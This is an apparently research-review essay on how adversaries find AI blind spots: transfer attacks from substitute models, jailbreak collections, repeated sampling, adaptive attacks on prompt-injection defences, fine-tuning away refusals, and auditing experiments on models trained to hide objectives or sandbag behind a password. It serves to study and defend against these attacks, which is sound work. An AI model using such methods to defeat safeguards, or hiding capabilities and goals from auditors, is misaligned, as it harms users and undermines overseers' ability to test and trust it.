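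OpenAI had switched off the bots' learning, which made copying a successful strategy more likely to work. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, teams repeated whatever had worked best, and only three teams had won by the end of the first 1,000 games. Another 26 teams won for the first time in the remaining 6,257 games, or about four per 1,000. Shared advice therefore seems to have helped the average team only slightly, if at all.

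Part of the reason may be that OpenAI Five chose its actions partly at random, so nobody could win by repeating recorded moves. The winning strategy also needed five coordinated players. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that the community had catalogued every weakness but found no exploit that was easy to carry out. However, the test lasted only four days, and nobody trained a program to attack OpenAI Five the way Wang and colleagues trained one to attack KataGo.

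### Jailbreaks in public chat logs

Copying a jailbreak takes less skill than copying a Go strategy, because a user can paste the text and change only the request. Large collections of chats contain both ordinary records and attack records, because a small share of users tried to get past the model's refusals and some succeeded.

*"Do Anything Now"* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people shared on forums, chat servers and websites between December 2022 and December 2023. Many were variants of each other, and the researchers sorted them into 131 groups. They found 28 accounts whose users kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. The five most effective prompts succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days.

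Those five were the best of a large collection, so a prompt picked at random would have done worse. Some of the test questions also covered subjects such as legal and financial advice, and the models often answered those without a jailbreak. Still, an adversary who found one of these prompts online could use it without having to develop a jailbreak.

In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) used language models to identify jailbreak tactics in real conversations, including those in WildChat, and grouped them into about 5,700 distinct kinds. A model then combined several tactics at a time and applied them to new harmful requests. The researchers report attacks up to 4.6 times as diverse and successful as those of earlier automated methods. Both the source of the tactics and the method of generating attacks had changed, so the figure doesn't show how much the conversation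 logs contributed. Measuring that would require running the same generator with tactics from the logs and again with tactics made up by a model.

In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2025) broke down the attacks in 32 research papers into basic skills and found that they could describe later jailbreaks largely as combinations of earlier skills. This suggests that later attacks reuse much of what was in old ones. But they were explaining attacks that already existed, which is easier than predicting which of the many possible combinations will work.

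An adversary with live queries can easily test combinations. Randomness in the model's outputs also helps this adversary because it can retry failed attempts, although randomness hinders someone replaying a long game. If a copied jailbreak works 30% of the time and each attempt is independent, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success.

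## Attacks prepared on a substitute model

An adversary who can't use the target freely can develop attacks on another model, where the target's owner won't notice the failed attempts, and then try them on the target. This can be useful even if few of the attacks transfer, because the adversary can prepare many and try them all.

The substitute may be an unrelated model of the same type, which an adversary can use while knowing almost nothing about the target. It may be a relative of the target, such as an earlier version or the public model that a company adapted to make its product, in which case the adversary needs to know only the target's origin. Or it may be an imitation that the adversary trains on the target's outputs. Training an imitation takes a large number of outputs, so published outputs could help most with this kind of substitute.

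### Copying an image classifier

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked a handwritten-digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind. They had uploaded the training images, but MetaMind's system trained the classifier automatically and returned only a label for each image it classified.

They started with 100 digits that they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. They asked the target to label these and trained a small network, the substitute, on the answers. They then made a new picture from each old one by shifting its pixels in the direction that most affected the substitute's output:

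$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda\,\operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_x F_y(x)\right)$$

Here y is the target's label for picture x, F<sub>y</sub> is the substitute's score for that label, and λ is the step size. The researchers had the target label the new pictures, retrained the substitute and repeated the process. Each round doubled the collection, so after six rounds they had 100 × 2<sup>6</sup> = 6,400 labelled pictures. When they altered 10,000 test digits to fool the substitute, the target mislabelled up to 78.7% of them. The rate reached 84.2% when they started from 150 digits taken from a standard test set, which the same six doublings expand to 9,600.

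The choice of queries was essential, because when the researchers sent pictures of random noise, the substitute learned nothing useful from the labels. But the substitute did not have to be accurate. The one that started from hand-drawn digits classified only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly, compared with about 95% for the target. In a second experiment with traffic signs, attacks from a substitute with 60% accuracy transferred at least as well as attacks from two others with 71%.

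In tests by Papernot and colleagues, knowing the target's design helped the attack, but the attack could work without that knowledge. When the substitute had the same design as the target, 76% of the altered digits fooled the target, compared with 43% to 66% for eight other designs. They also conclude that the substitute's design matters little, which these figures only partly support.

The same approach fooled models hosted by Amazon 96% of the time and models hosted by Google 89% of the time. These targets were less impressive than they may sound. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service trained models on its users' own data, and was separate from the image-recognition product that Google had trained on its much larger collection.

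### Why a rough copy can be enough

A very simple classifier shows why an inaccurate substitute can still be useful. Suppose the target multiplies each of d input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the adversary can change each value by at most ε, the most effective attack changes every value by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. An adversary with only a substitute has to use the substitute's signs. If all the target's weights have size w, and the substitute has the right sign for a fraction a of them, the target's score moves by

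$$\Delta = \varepsilon w d\,(2a-1)$$

If a picture has 784 pixels and the substitute gets 60% of the signs right, the combined effect equals that of 157 pixels whose effects all add up. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically leaving the effect of about 28 pixels (the square root of 784). A substitute only slightly better than guessing therefore produces more than five times the effect of random changes.

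Real networks are more complicated, but Papernot and colleagues found that the gradients of their substitutes were correlated with the target's. A substitute and its target don't have to be the same kind of model. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that neural networks and logistic regression, a much simpler method, could serve as substitutes for every other technique studied except decision trees. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that changes computed on neural networks even shift people's judgements of images, though far less than they shift machines' judgements.

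An adversary can sometimes train a substitute from scratch instead of imitating the target. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, using programs that play Atari video games. When the adversary had access to the game but not the target, it trained its own player and used that player's network to compute small changes to the picture on the screen. The tests covered four games and three training methods. The attack did the most damage when the adversary had the target's own network, less when it had a player trained by the same method, and the least when the training method was different. Even then, the target's score usually fell substantially.

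*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) still uses a substitute player when the attacker has no access to the target's internals. In all these experiments, however, the adversary can alter the target's observations. An opponent at chess or Go has to reach a bad position through legal moves, while the target is also choosing moves.

### From one Go engine to another

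Wang and colleagues tested the ring-capturing program on two engines it had never practised against. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and five of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. With so few wins, the true rates could be anywhere from about 3% to 12% for Leela Zero and 1% to 8% for ELF OpenGo. The results are still notable because even the best human players almost never beat either engine at the level used in the tests.

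The figures probably understate how much the engines share KataGo's blind spot, because the program was still predicting KataGo's replies and its new opponents kept playing different ones. Pelrine, who could adjust his plan during a game, had more success than the program against Leela Zero.

Close relatives of a target are not always good substitutes either. One adversary was trained against KataGo's latest network and another against an older, weaker one, and each did better against the network it had trained against. At first, the adversary that tricked KataGo into passing beat both versions more than 90% of the time. As it kept training against the latest network, it came to rely on details that the two versions did not share, and its win rate against the older one fell to about 22%.

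An adversary could improve its predictions by learning to imitate the new opponent. In *Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022), one network learns to predict the target's actions from its play, and the adversary uses these predictions to choose its own actions. Both networks keep learning as the games continue. Wang and colleagues expected an imitation of KataGo to need more than the tens of millions of observations used in simulated robotics. At about 175 KataGo moves per game, even ten million observations would take some 57,000 games.

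KataGo's public training games contain far more moves than that, and an adversary could train an imitation on them without playing KataGo at all. The imitation would probably predict KataGo's moves well in ordinary positions and less well in the strange ones that the attack creates. It might still misjudge large rings, since they would be as rare in its training data as in KataGo's. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo had the same weakness, though they were not copies of KataGo. If the imitation shared the flaw, an adversary could discover it there and try the attack on KataGo, but nobody appears to have tested this.

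### Jailbreaks computed on open models

In 2023, attacks developed on small open language models seemed likely to work on almost any commercial one. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used gradients from open models to compute short strings of text that made those models comply with harmful requests. They then added the same strings to 388 other requests, which they sent to commercial models whose weights they did not have.

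| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Best string prepared on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| String prepared on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four strings | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

In the highest figures, a request counts as broken if any of the four strings worked. PaLM 2 also had eight chances to answer each time, while the GPT and Claude models had one, so its figures aren't comparable with theirs. But the strings clearly had an effect, because requests without them almost always failed.

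Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models were easier to break because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. If so, Vicuna was already an imitation of the target, though its makers had built it for other reasons. The results in the table fit this explanation only loosely. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may simply have been less resistant to attacks than Claude 2, and the explanation doesn't account for PaLM 2. In another test, strings prepared on models trained on Claude's outputs had the highest average success across a group of commercial models. This result is inconclusive because the explanation predicts an advantage against Claude in particular.

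The researchers also found that a string's success on commercial models rose during the first half of the optimisation and then declined, even as the string continued to fit the open models better. The passing attack on KataGo became less effective against the older network in much the same way.

Other researchers soon disputed how general the result was, including Meade, Patel and Reddy in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024). Angell, Brinkmann and He cite that paper in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025) as evidence that transfer is inconsistent and sometimes hard to find, especially against models with extensive safety training.

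Later measurements support the sceptics about this attack. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tried it on 100 harmful requests, with up to 15 attempts at each. It succeeded on 99 requests against GPT-3.5, 15 against GPT-4o and two against Claude Sonnet 4. The plain requests, also tried up to 15 times each, succeeded on 56, seven and five. The attack therefore helped a great deal against GPT-3.5, the oldest model, perhaps a little against GPT-4o, and not at all against Claude Sonnet 4.

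Attacks could still transfer, however. Another attack in the same category broke Claude Sonnet 4 on 44 requests, but GPT-4o on only nine. An adversary may also not need a substitute. A method that disguises the request with a ready-made template broke GPT-4o on 98 requests and Claude Sonnet 4 on 60, with up to 36 attempts per request. None of these models is current in late 2026.

### Which jailbreaks transfer, and between which models

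Angell and colleagues looked for a way to predict transfer. They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They combined 313 harmful requests with 33 known jailbreak methods to make 10,329 prompts, then collected ten answers to each prompt from every model, about two million in all. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was.

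A jailbreak's strength was its average score over ten answers from the source model. This average separates a jailbreak that works nearly every time from one that worked once by luck. A jailbreak succeeded on the target model if the best of the target's ten answers scored at least 0.5.

The researchers also measured how similarly two models represent text internally. They gave each model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its internal activity about four-fifths of the way through the network. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. If G<sub>A</sub> and G<sub>B</sub> are the sets of all such neighbouring pairs in models A and B, the similarity of the models is

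$$m = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}$$

This is 1 if the models agree on every neighbour and 0 if they agree on none. If they agree on half of the neighbours, it is 50/150, or one third.

Strong jailbreaks were more likely than weak ones to transfer to another model, and a jailbreak's strength predicted transfer better when the two models were similar. No highly similar pair had weak transfer. Transfer between dissimilar models ranged from weak to strong, so low similarity doesn't guarantee protection from transferred jailbreaks.

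The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues think this means the relationship strengthens as models grow, but only six of the 20 models were that large, giving 15 pairs. Three of the six were versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters. Models from one developer may share training data and safety methods as well as internal representations, so these comparisons can't show which of them causes transfer.

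### Exposed base models

Many companies build products by fine-tuning a public model, which makes that public model an obvious substitute. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned each of eight safety-trained public chat models on five tasks, such as coding and mathematics. They prepared jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests and counted those that worked on both the public model and its fine-tuned version.

They ran Zou and colleagues' search method with different levels of access, which is close to the controlled comparison that is missing elsewhere. The averages below are across the eight public models.

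| Where the adversary prepared the attack | Average success | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On the fine-tuned target itself | 49.8% | 29.6–70.2% |
| On its public base model | 21.9% | 9.4–39.6% |
| On other models, combining several strings | 13.1% | 0.6–40.2% |
| On its public base model, with a new method | 75.9% | 62.6–89.0% |

With the older method, the adversary succeeded less than half as often when it prepared strings on the target's base model instead of the target itself. The base model was still a better substitute than unrelated models in six of the eight cases. The exceptions were one of the Llama 2 models and DeepSeek. Strings prepared on unrelated models succeeded 40% of the time against the versions of that Llama 2 model, compared with 24% for strings prepared on the base model.

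The new method made much better use of the same access. The adversary fine-tunes several versions of the public model and records which jailbreaks still work on them. It then trains a simple classifier to predict this from the public model's internal activity, and uses the predictions to guide its search. For one Llama 2 model, the predictions were right about 75% of the time. They must have contained useful information, because the attack that used them succeeded far more often than the older one. The 75% figure alone doesn't show this, since always predicting failure would be just as accurate if only a quarter of the jailbreaks survived fine-tuning.

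The new method beat the older one even when the older one had the target's weights. Keeping the fine-tuned weights secret therefore offers less protection than the older attack suggested. The result doesn't show that a base model is more useful than the target, since an adversary with the target's weights could also use a better method. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned all the targets themselves on public data, and the adversary practised on the other four versions of the same model. A company might add safety training or filters that an adversary could not reproduce as easily.

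### Imitating a language model from its harmless answers

An adversary that has no model related to the target can try to train one. Angell and colleagues trained a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" from a different family, using the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also included 5,120 of the student's own refusals to preserve its ability to refuse. They sent the teacher no harmful requests while training the student, so the teacher's owner would have had no jailbreak attempts to detect.

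They did this with three pairs of models. In each pair, similarity rose quickly, then levelled off before the student had gone through the data once. The largest increase was from 0.28 to 0.42, when a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters was trained to imitate a Gemma model with 27 billion. By the formula above, the two models shared about 44 of each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours before training and about 59 after.

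Transfer to the teacher improved in all three pairs. Existing jailbreaks that were strong on the student became more likely to work on the teacher, and so did new ones that the researchers computed with the student's weights. The improvement appeared at every level of strength they tested. The harmless answers therefore helped an attacker find prompts that produced harmful answers.

This is the most direct evidence that ordinary outputs can help an adversary find a language model's blind spots. Angell and colleagues think jailbreaks exploit the way a model represents text in general, and an imitation picks up some of this even from recipes and homework questions. Jailbreaks therefore seem to differ from the combination lock, where even a perfect imitation of normal behaviour would not reveal the combination. The result also makes the suggestion about Vicuna and ChatGPT more plausible.

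The 52,000 instructions came from a public dataset and were not designed to reveal anything about the teacher. An adversary might therefore get a similar benefit from a published collection of chats with the target, without querying it. Angell and colleagues did not test this. Real chats would include more repetition and long conversations, and the answers might come from several versions of the target.

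The researchers compared each student with the same model before training, but any further training might change which jailbreaks work well on it. Comparing it with a student trained on an unrelated model's answers would show how much of the improvement came from imitating this particular teacher. The teachers were open models with at most 27 billion parameters, and a small student may capture much less of a large commercial model. When the researchers had a small Llama model imitate a larger Llama model, similarity hardly changed, which suggests that imitation has limits.

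Angell and colleagues recommend adding separate classifiers to check a model's inputs and outputs, because an imitation of the model can reveal weaknesses that remain in the original after safety training. Developers can update the classifiers without retraining the model.

Defenders can use transfer too. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) generated 30,000 prompts with jailbreak methods aimed at three large models, then tried them on six small models with 125 million to one billion parameters. Transfer rates varied widely, and two of the smallest models were especially susceptible, possibly because they had little safety training. Their failures are therefore weak evidence of a flaw shared with the large models.

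To work as a defence, the small model only has to respond differently to jailbreaks and ordinary requests. Cai and colleagues have it draft 20 answers before a prompt reaches the large model, and block the prompt if more than 15% of the drafts are unsafe. Compared with a filter that reads only the prompt, this method reduced the rate of missed jailbreaks by 32% on average, while accepting 98% of harmless requests.

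## What queries, internal scores and weights each add for language models

An adversary with an account on the target's website can test jailbreaks on the real model, so it doesn't need an imitation. Internal scores and weights would give it more information, but few studies have attacked the same model with equal effort at each level of access to measure how much they help. Most compare attacks that differ in design as well as access, or models that differ in how well their developers defended them.

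### Repeating a request

Because a language model's answers vary, an adversary can simply send the same request again. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

$$P(k) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has a 3.4% chance of success, an adversary has a 16% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 94% chance in 80. On this reasoning, repeated attempts would eventually get past almost any refusal.

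Luo and Han sent 100 harmful requests to several models without any jailbreak, repeating each request up to 5, 15, 36 or 80 times. They counted a request as broken if any attempt produced a harmful answer. The top row below shows the formula's predictions if every request has the same 3.4% chance of producing a harmful answer on each attempt, a rate that fits Llama 3's result for five attempts.

| | 5 attempts | 15 attempts | 36 attempts | 80 attempts |
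| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formula, p = 3.4% | 16% | 40% | 71% | 94% |
| Llama 3 | 16% | 22% | 26% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 56% | 63% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 7% | 8% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 5% | 6% | 9% |

The formula fails because some requests are more likely to succeed than others. Suppose that a quarter of the requests succeed 20% of the time and the rest never do. Applied to that quarter alone, the formula gives totals of 17%, 24%, 25% and 25%, which is close to the Llama 3 row. The first few attempts succeed on most of the vulnerable requests, and further attempts mostly go to requests that the model refuses every time.

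The related Llama-3.1-8B eventually gave harmful answers to most of Angell, Singhal and colleagues' plain requests when each was tried 10,000 times, so "never" is too strong. Success can therefore keep rising over a very large number of attempts, but far more slowly than the formula suggests.

Attempts also depend on each other for reasons unrelated to the request. If a filter detects a particular jailbreak, it will probably block the same text again. A company may close an account after noticing fifty refused requests from it. But an adversary who learns from refusals is more likely to succeed on later attempts than on earlier ones.

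### Learning from the answers

Luo and Han also tested four automated attacks that use a language model to write prompts, with the same limit of 80 queries per request. One, which refines its prompts as it goes, broke GPT-4o on 36 of the 100 requests, while simply repeating the request broke it on 11. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 17 and nine. Clever queries add little against a model that repetition would soon break anyway. Against Vicuna, an older and weakly defended model, repetition succeeded on 98 requests and this attack on only 75.

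The attack's design mattered at least as much as the number of queries. Another of the four attacks succeeded on 87 requests against GPT-4o but only 12 against Claude Sonnet 4, so neither attack was better against both models.

The same caution applies to published query counts. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a success rate of up to 94% on GPT-4o in 30 queries for the attack that reached 36% in Luo and Han's test. The two figures may reflect different requests, judges or versions of GPT-4o, but they are too far apart for either to serve as a general estimate of how often an attack succeeds with 30 or 80 queries.

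In a conversation, an adversary can also use the model's answers by following up on a partial reply. In *Proprietary Problems*, a test of 15 commercial models by the security vendor Cisco, the attack success rate rose from 2.2% with single messages to 11.2% with several messages for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4. It rose by more than 54 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro but fell for three Amazon models.

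### Published defences against adaptive attackers

Developers often test a new defence against a fixed set of old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences with attackers who could adapt to them. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Some of the defences deal with jailbreaks and the others with prompt injections, which are instructions an adversary hides in an email, web page or other text so that a model reading it for someone else will follow them.

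| Type of defence | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | 95–99% |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96–100% |
| Separate filters | 4 | 71–94% |
| Checks that rely on a secret | 2 | Over 80% and 95% |

The rates aren't comparable between rows, because the researchers used different tests and chose whichever attack they expected to work best on each defence. They also changed several things at once from the original tests, giving their attackers more computing power, the ability to send queries and, usually, knowledge of how the defence worked.

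One experiment measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the design of MELON, a defence that runs the model a second time on an altered task and compares what it does in the two runs. On Llama 3.3 70B, an automated search given no information about MELON got past it 76% of the time. Given the published paper and the code, the search succeeded 95% of the time. Knowing the design therefore added about 19 percentage points, though trial and error already worked well without it.

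The results for models with no added defence show the value of queries most clearly. The fixed attack in this table is a standard public template that takes no queries to develop. In the search, another model used earlier results to propose new versions, with up to 800 queries per task.

| Model | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
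| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, retrained to resist injections | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

The medians leave out tasks on which the search never succeeded, so they understate the work needed against GPT-5 Mini. Even so, a developer who tested GPT-5 Mini only with the fixed attack would have found no weakness, while the search succeeded on more than a third of the tasks within 58 queries each. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Nasr and colleagues think several separate searches would use extra queries better than one long search, as one would expect if a search can get stuck on a bad idea.

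They also held a public contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants, who did not know which defences they might be facing. People and the automated search both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. This compares the combined results of many people with a single run of the search. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

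Most submissions failed. In one challenge, about one submission in 500 succeeded against GPT-5 Mini. A defence can therefore stop 99.8% of attempts and still fail when many people attack it, especially if they can see their results and try again.

### What internal scores reveal

When a language model writes a reply, it gives each possible next piece of text a probability. Researchers disagree on what to call access to these probabilities. Nasr and colleagues call it black-box, Park and colleagues call it gray-box, and Wu and colleagues call it white-box.

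The scores let an adversary measure how likely a rare reply is. Suppose a model would give a particular harmful reply once in a million attempts. An adversary who sees only text would need about 3 million answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An adversary with the scores can calculate the reply's probability from a single run by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens. If a change to the prompt then makes the reply ten times as likely, the adversary can see the increase immediately, even though the model still refuses almost every time.

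Such a number describes only one exact wording, but a model can give the same harmful help in countless others. This may be why Nasr and colleagues found the probabilities unhelpful for their search attack, which relied on the target's written output and another model's grade of each attempt from 1 to 10. Their reinforcement learning attack did use the target's internal scores, and it broke a defence called Circuit Breakers on every request they tested. They didn't run either attack both with and without the scores, so the results don't show how much the scores helped.

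Park and colleagues ran one black-box, one gray-box and one white-box attack on each of seven open models. The attacks differ in method as well as access, so differences in their success can't be attributed to access alone. Their ranking was also unstable. Giving Llama-2-7B a system prompt that made it conscientious raised the black-box attack's success rate by 4 percentage points and the gray-box attack's by 56, and left the white-box attack's unchanged. Someone comparing the attacks under a single system prompt could easily mistake such an effect for the value of access.

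### How much the weights help the search

An adversary with the weights can compute gradients, which are very useful for attacking image classifiers because the adversary can change each pixel slightly. Text is harder to attack because words can't be changed by small amounts. The adversary can use gradients to pick candidate words to replace, but has to run the model to find out whether a replacement works.

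The gradient method of Zou and colleagues runs the model 512 times at each of 500 steps to produce one short string, according to Nasr and colleagues. Those 256,000 runs are practical on a private copy of the model but would be conspicuous on someone else's website.

Nasr and colleagues tried both a gradient attack and their reinforcement-learning attack on one of the 12 defences. The gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time and the reinforcement-learning attack 98%. Both rates are so close to 100% that a difference between the methods would be hard to see, but Nasr and colleagues also describe current gradient attacks on language models as unreliable and recommend methods that work directly with text. Tan and colleagues' experiments suggest a larger benefit from having the target's weights. One method did far better with those weights than with the weights of the target's base model, though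 a better-designed attack without the target's weights then did better still.

So far, gradients have helped adversaries less with language models than with image models. This could change, because the difference comes from the methods available rather than from a limit on what the weights contain.

A copy of the weights also lets an adversary control how the model runs. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, asked a Chinese model directly for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and it complied 0.3% of the time. When they could also control part of the model's reply, it complied up to 99.4% of the time. Because the model and subject matter were the same, this is one of the clearest measurements of what an extra form of access can do. A company can offer the same control through its online service, so an adversary doesn't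 always need the weights.

### Retraining the model

An adversary who has the weights can also retrain the model until it stops refusing. Wu and colleagues cite several studies in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples substantially weakened a model's safety training. The effect lasts, and the adversary no longer has to find a special phrasing for each request.

This benefit is separate from a better search for blind spots. The adversary can remove the model's refusals even if the original model has no blind spot, meaning no class of requests that reliably gets past them.

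An adversary that wants harmful information can get it from its own altered copy of the model. But altering a copy doesn't help when the adversary needs to mislead a model that somebody else is running, as in prompt injection. A Go player who retrained a private copy of KataGo to play badly, for example, would gain nothing, because the opponent would still be running the original. In such cases the weights help only with the search for blind spots.

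Simple comparisons of open and closed models mix these benefits together. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), head of the red team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Part of the gap may come from gradients and unlimited private queries. But a closed model usually also has filters that a downloaded model lacks, and its users can't retrain it, so the factor of 15 doesn't show how much the weights help anyone find blind spots.

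Comparing models by their attack-resistance scores can also understate what access to weights adds. In August, the security vendor F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) gave the open-weight Nemotron-3 Ultra 94.65 for resistance to attack and Claude Opus 5 94.68. Someone who can only send prompts might find the two equally hard to break, but someone who wants a model without refusals could retrain Nemotron and couldn't retrain Claude.

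To isolate how much weights help the search for blind spots, researchers could give one team an open model's weights and another team only query access. The team with the weights could retrain its copy or study the copy's internals in any way that helped its search, but researchers would count only the inputs that also worked on the original model.

### Hidden behaviour and the auditors who look for it

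Developers also employ auditors to look for flaws. Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need the weights, as well as information such as training data and documentation, because queries alone can miss serious problems. Several experiments have since tested this by planting a flaw in a model and asking auditors to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit known errors in the scoring systems that developers use for training, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had both the weights and the training data uncovered the problem, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

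This fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but only one team had restricted access. If one of four equally able teams was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the restricted team. The successful teams also had the training data as well as the weights. Someone may be able to find a flaw by reading documents that describe or demonstrate it, without looking inside the model, so the result can't show what the weights contributed.

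Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, removed the differences between teams by using an AI agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if at least one was right.

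With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. Its success rate rose to between 51.6% and 58% with three black-box tools that used a helper model to write many varied prompts and collect the answers. Without the helper, the same three techniques left the rate at about 35%, so much of the benefit came from asking more, and more varied, questions. The tools also gave the agent some control over the format of the conversation, which an ordinary chat user lacks.

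Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity did worse. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate, but lowered it by nearly four points on models with the strongest training against confession. One tool meant to make models more honest cut overall success to 22.3%, partly because the models' answers began to include confessions to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed up these false leads.

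Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often used its tools badly. One black-box tool went unused in two thirds of the investigations that offered it. When the agent investigated a model that was secretly hostile to AI regulation, it uncovered the behaviour in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, and in eight with a white-box tool that picks out concepts active inside the model. But another white-box tool succeeded in 14 attempts, and two black-box tools in 15 each.

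*AuditBench* is thus good evidence about what a fairly small AI agent can do with current tools, but weaker evidence against giving skilled people the weights. Its hidden behaviours also came from brief, narrow training, so they may leave clearer traces than flaws that develop during ordinary training.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues let auditors retrain the models they were investigating. Sandbagging is when a model hides what it can do, for example by deliberately failing a test of dangerous skills. One team prepared five models, two of which did much worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the team gave them odd habits to mislead the auditors. Marks and colleagues had not used such decoys.

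The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying prompts and measuring internal activity. They judged only one of the five models correctly, wrongly accusing all three harmless models and missing one of the sandbaggers. The internal measurements pointed to deception in a sandbagging model but also raised false alarms about the harmless models, and the auditors struggled to tell which results to trust.

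The auditors then had another 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models. Training on a single correct example from the test restored a sandbagging model's full ability, which exposed the one they had missed. They still classified only two of the five correctly, because the same training sometimes improved harmless models too. By then the auditors had also spent more time with the models, although nobody had told them their first-round results.

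This supports a narrower version of Casper and colleagues' claim. The auditors recovered abilities by retraining the models that they had failed to find by querying them, but recovering an ability is easier than proving that the model was hiding it. The experiment included only two sandbagging models and one team of auditors, which is too few to give a reliable success rate for either kind of access.

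### What government testers can use

The British and American government testers, AISI and CAISI, have more access than the public. The law firm Burges Salmon summarised what Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed about this access in September 2025. Both agencies tested successive versions of the filters around Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and found universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. Anthropic changed the design of the filters in response. OpenAI gave AISI non-public access to GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, including "helpful-only" versions that it had not trained to refuse.

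Access to separate parts of a system can greatly reduce the number of attempts a tester needs. Suppose that a filter and the model behind it each stop 99% of attempts, independently. A tester who sees only the final answer will succeed about once in 10,000 attempts and won't know which part stopped the others. If the tester can query each part separately, finding a weakness takes about 100 attempts per part. The tester still has to find a single input that exploits both weaknesses, and there may not be one, but already knowing the weaknesses gives the search a starting point.

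Much of this access serves other purposes. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking to measure what the models could do without them. The results show how much damage a successful jailbreak might cause, but not how hard the safeguards would be to defeat.

AISI reports finding dozens of vulnerabilities while testing biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Combined with a way of hijacking the agent, they let an attacker take control in about half of trials, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Skilled testers with deep access found many flaws in this joint work, but these reports don't estimate how many the same people would have found with an ordinary account, so it is unclear how much the access helped.

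### How long experts take

AISI's red team measures safeguards by how long it takes to break them. Davies compares two models released six months apart. The team needed about ten minutes to break the earlier one with a public attack, and more than seven hours to break the later one. As of December 2025, the team had still broken every model it had tried.

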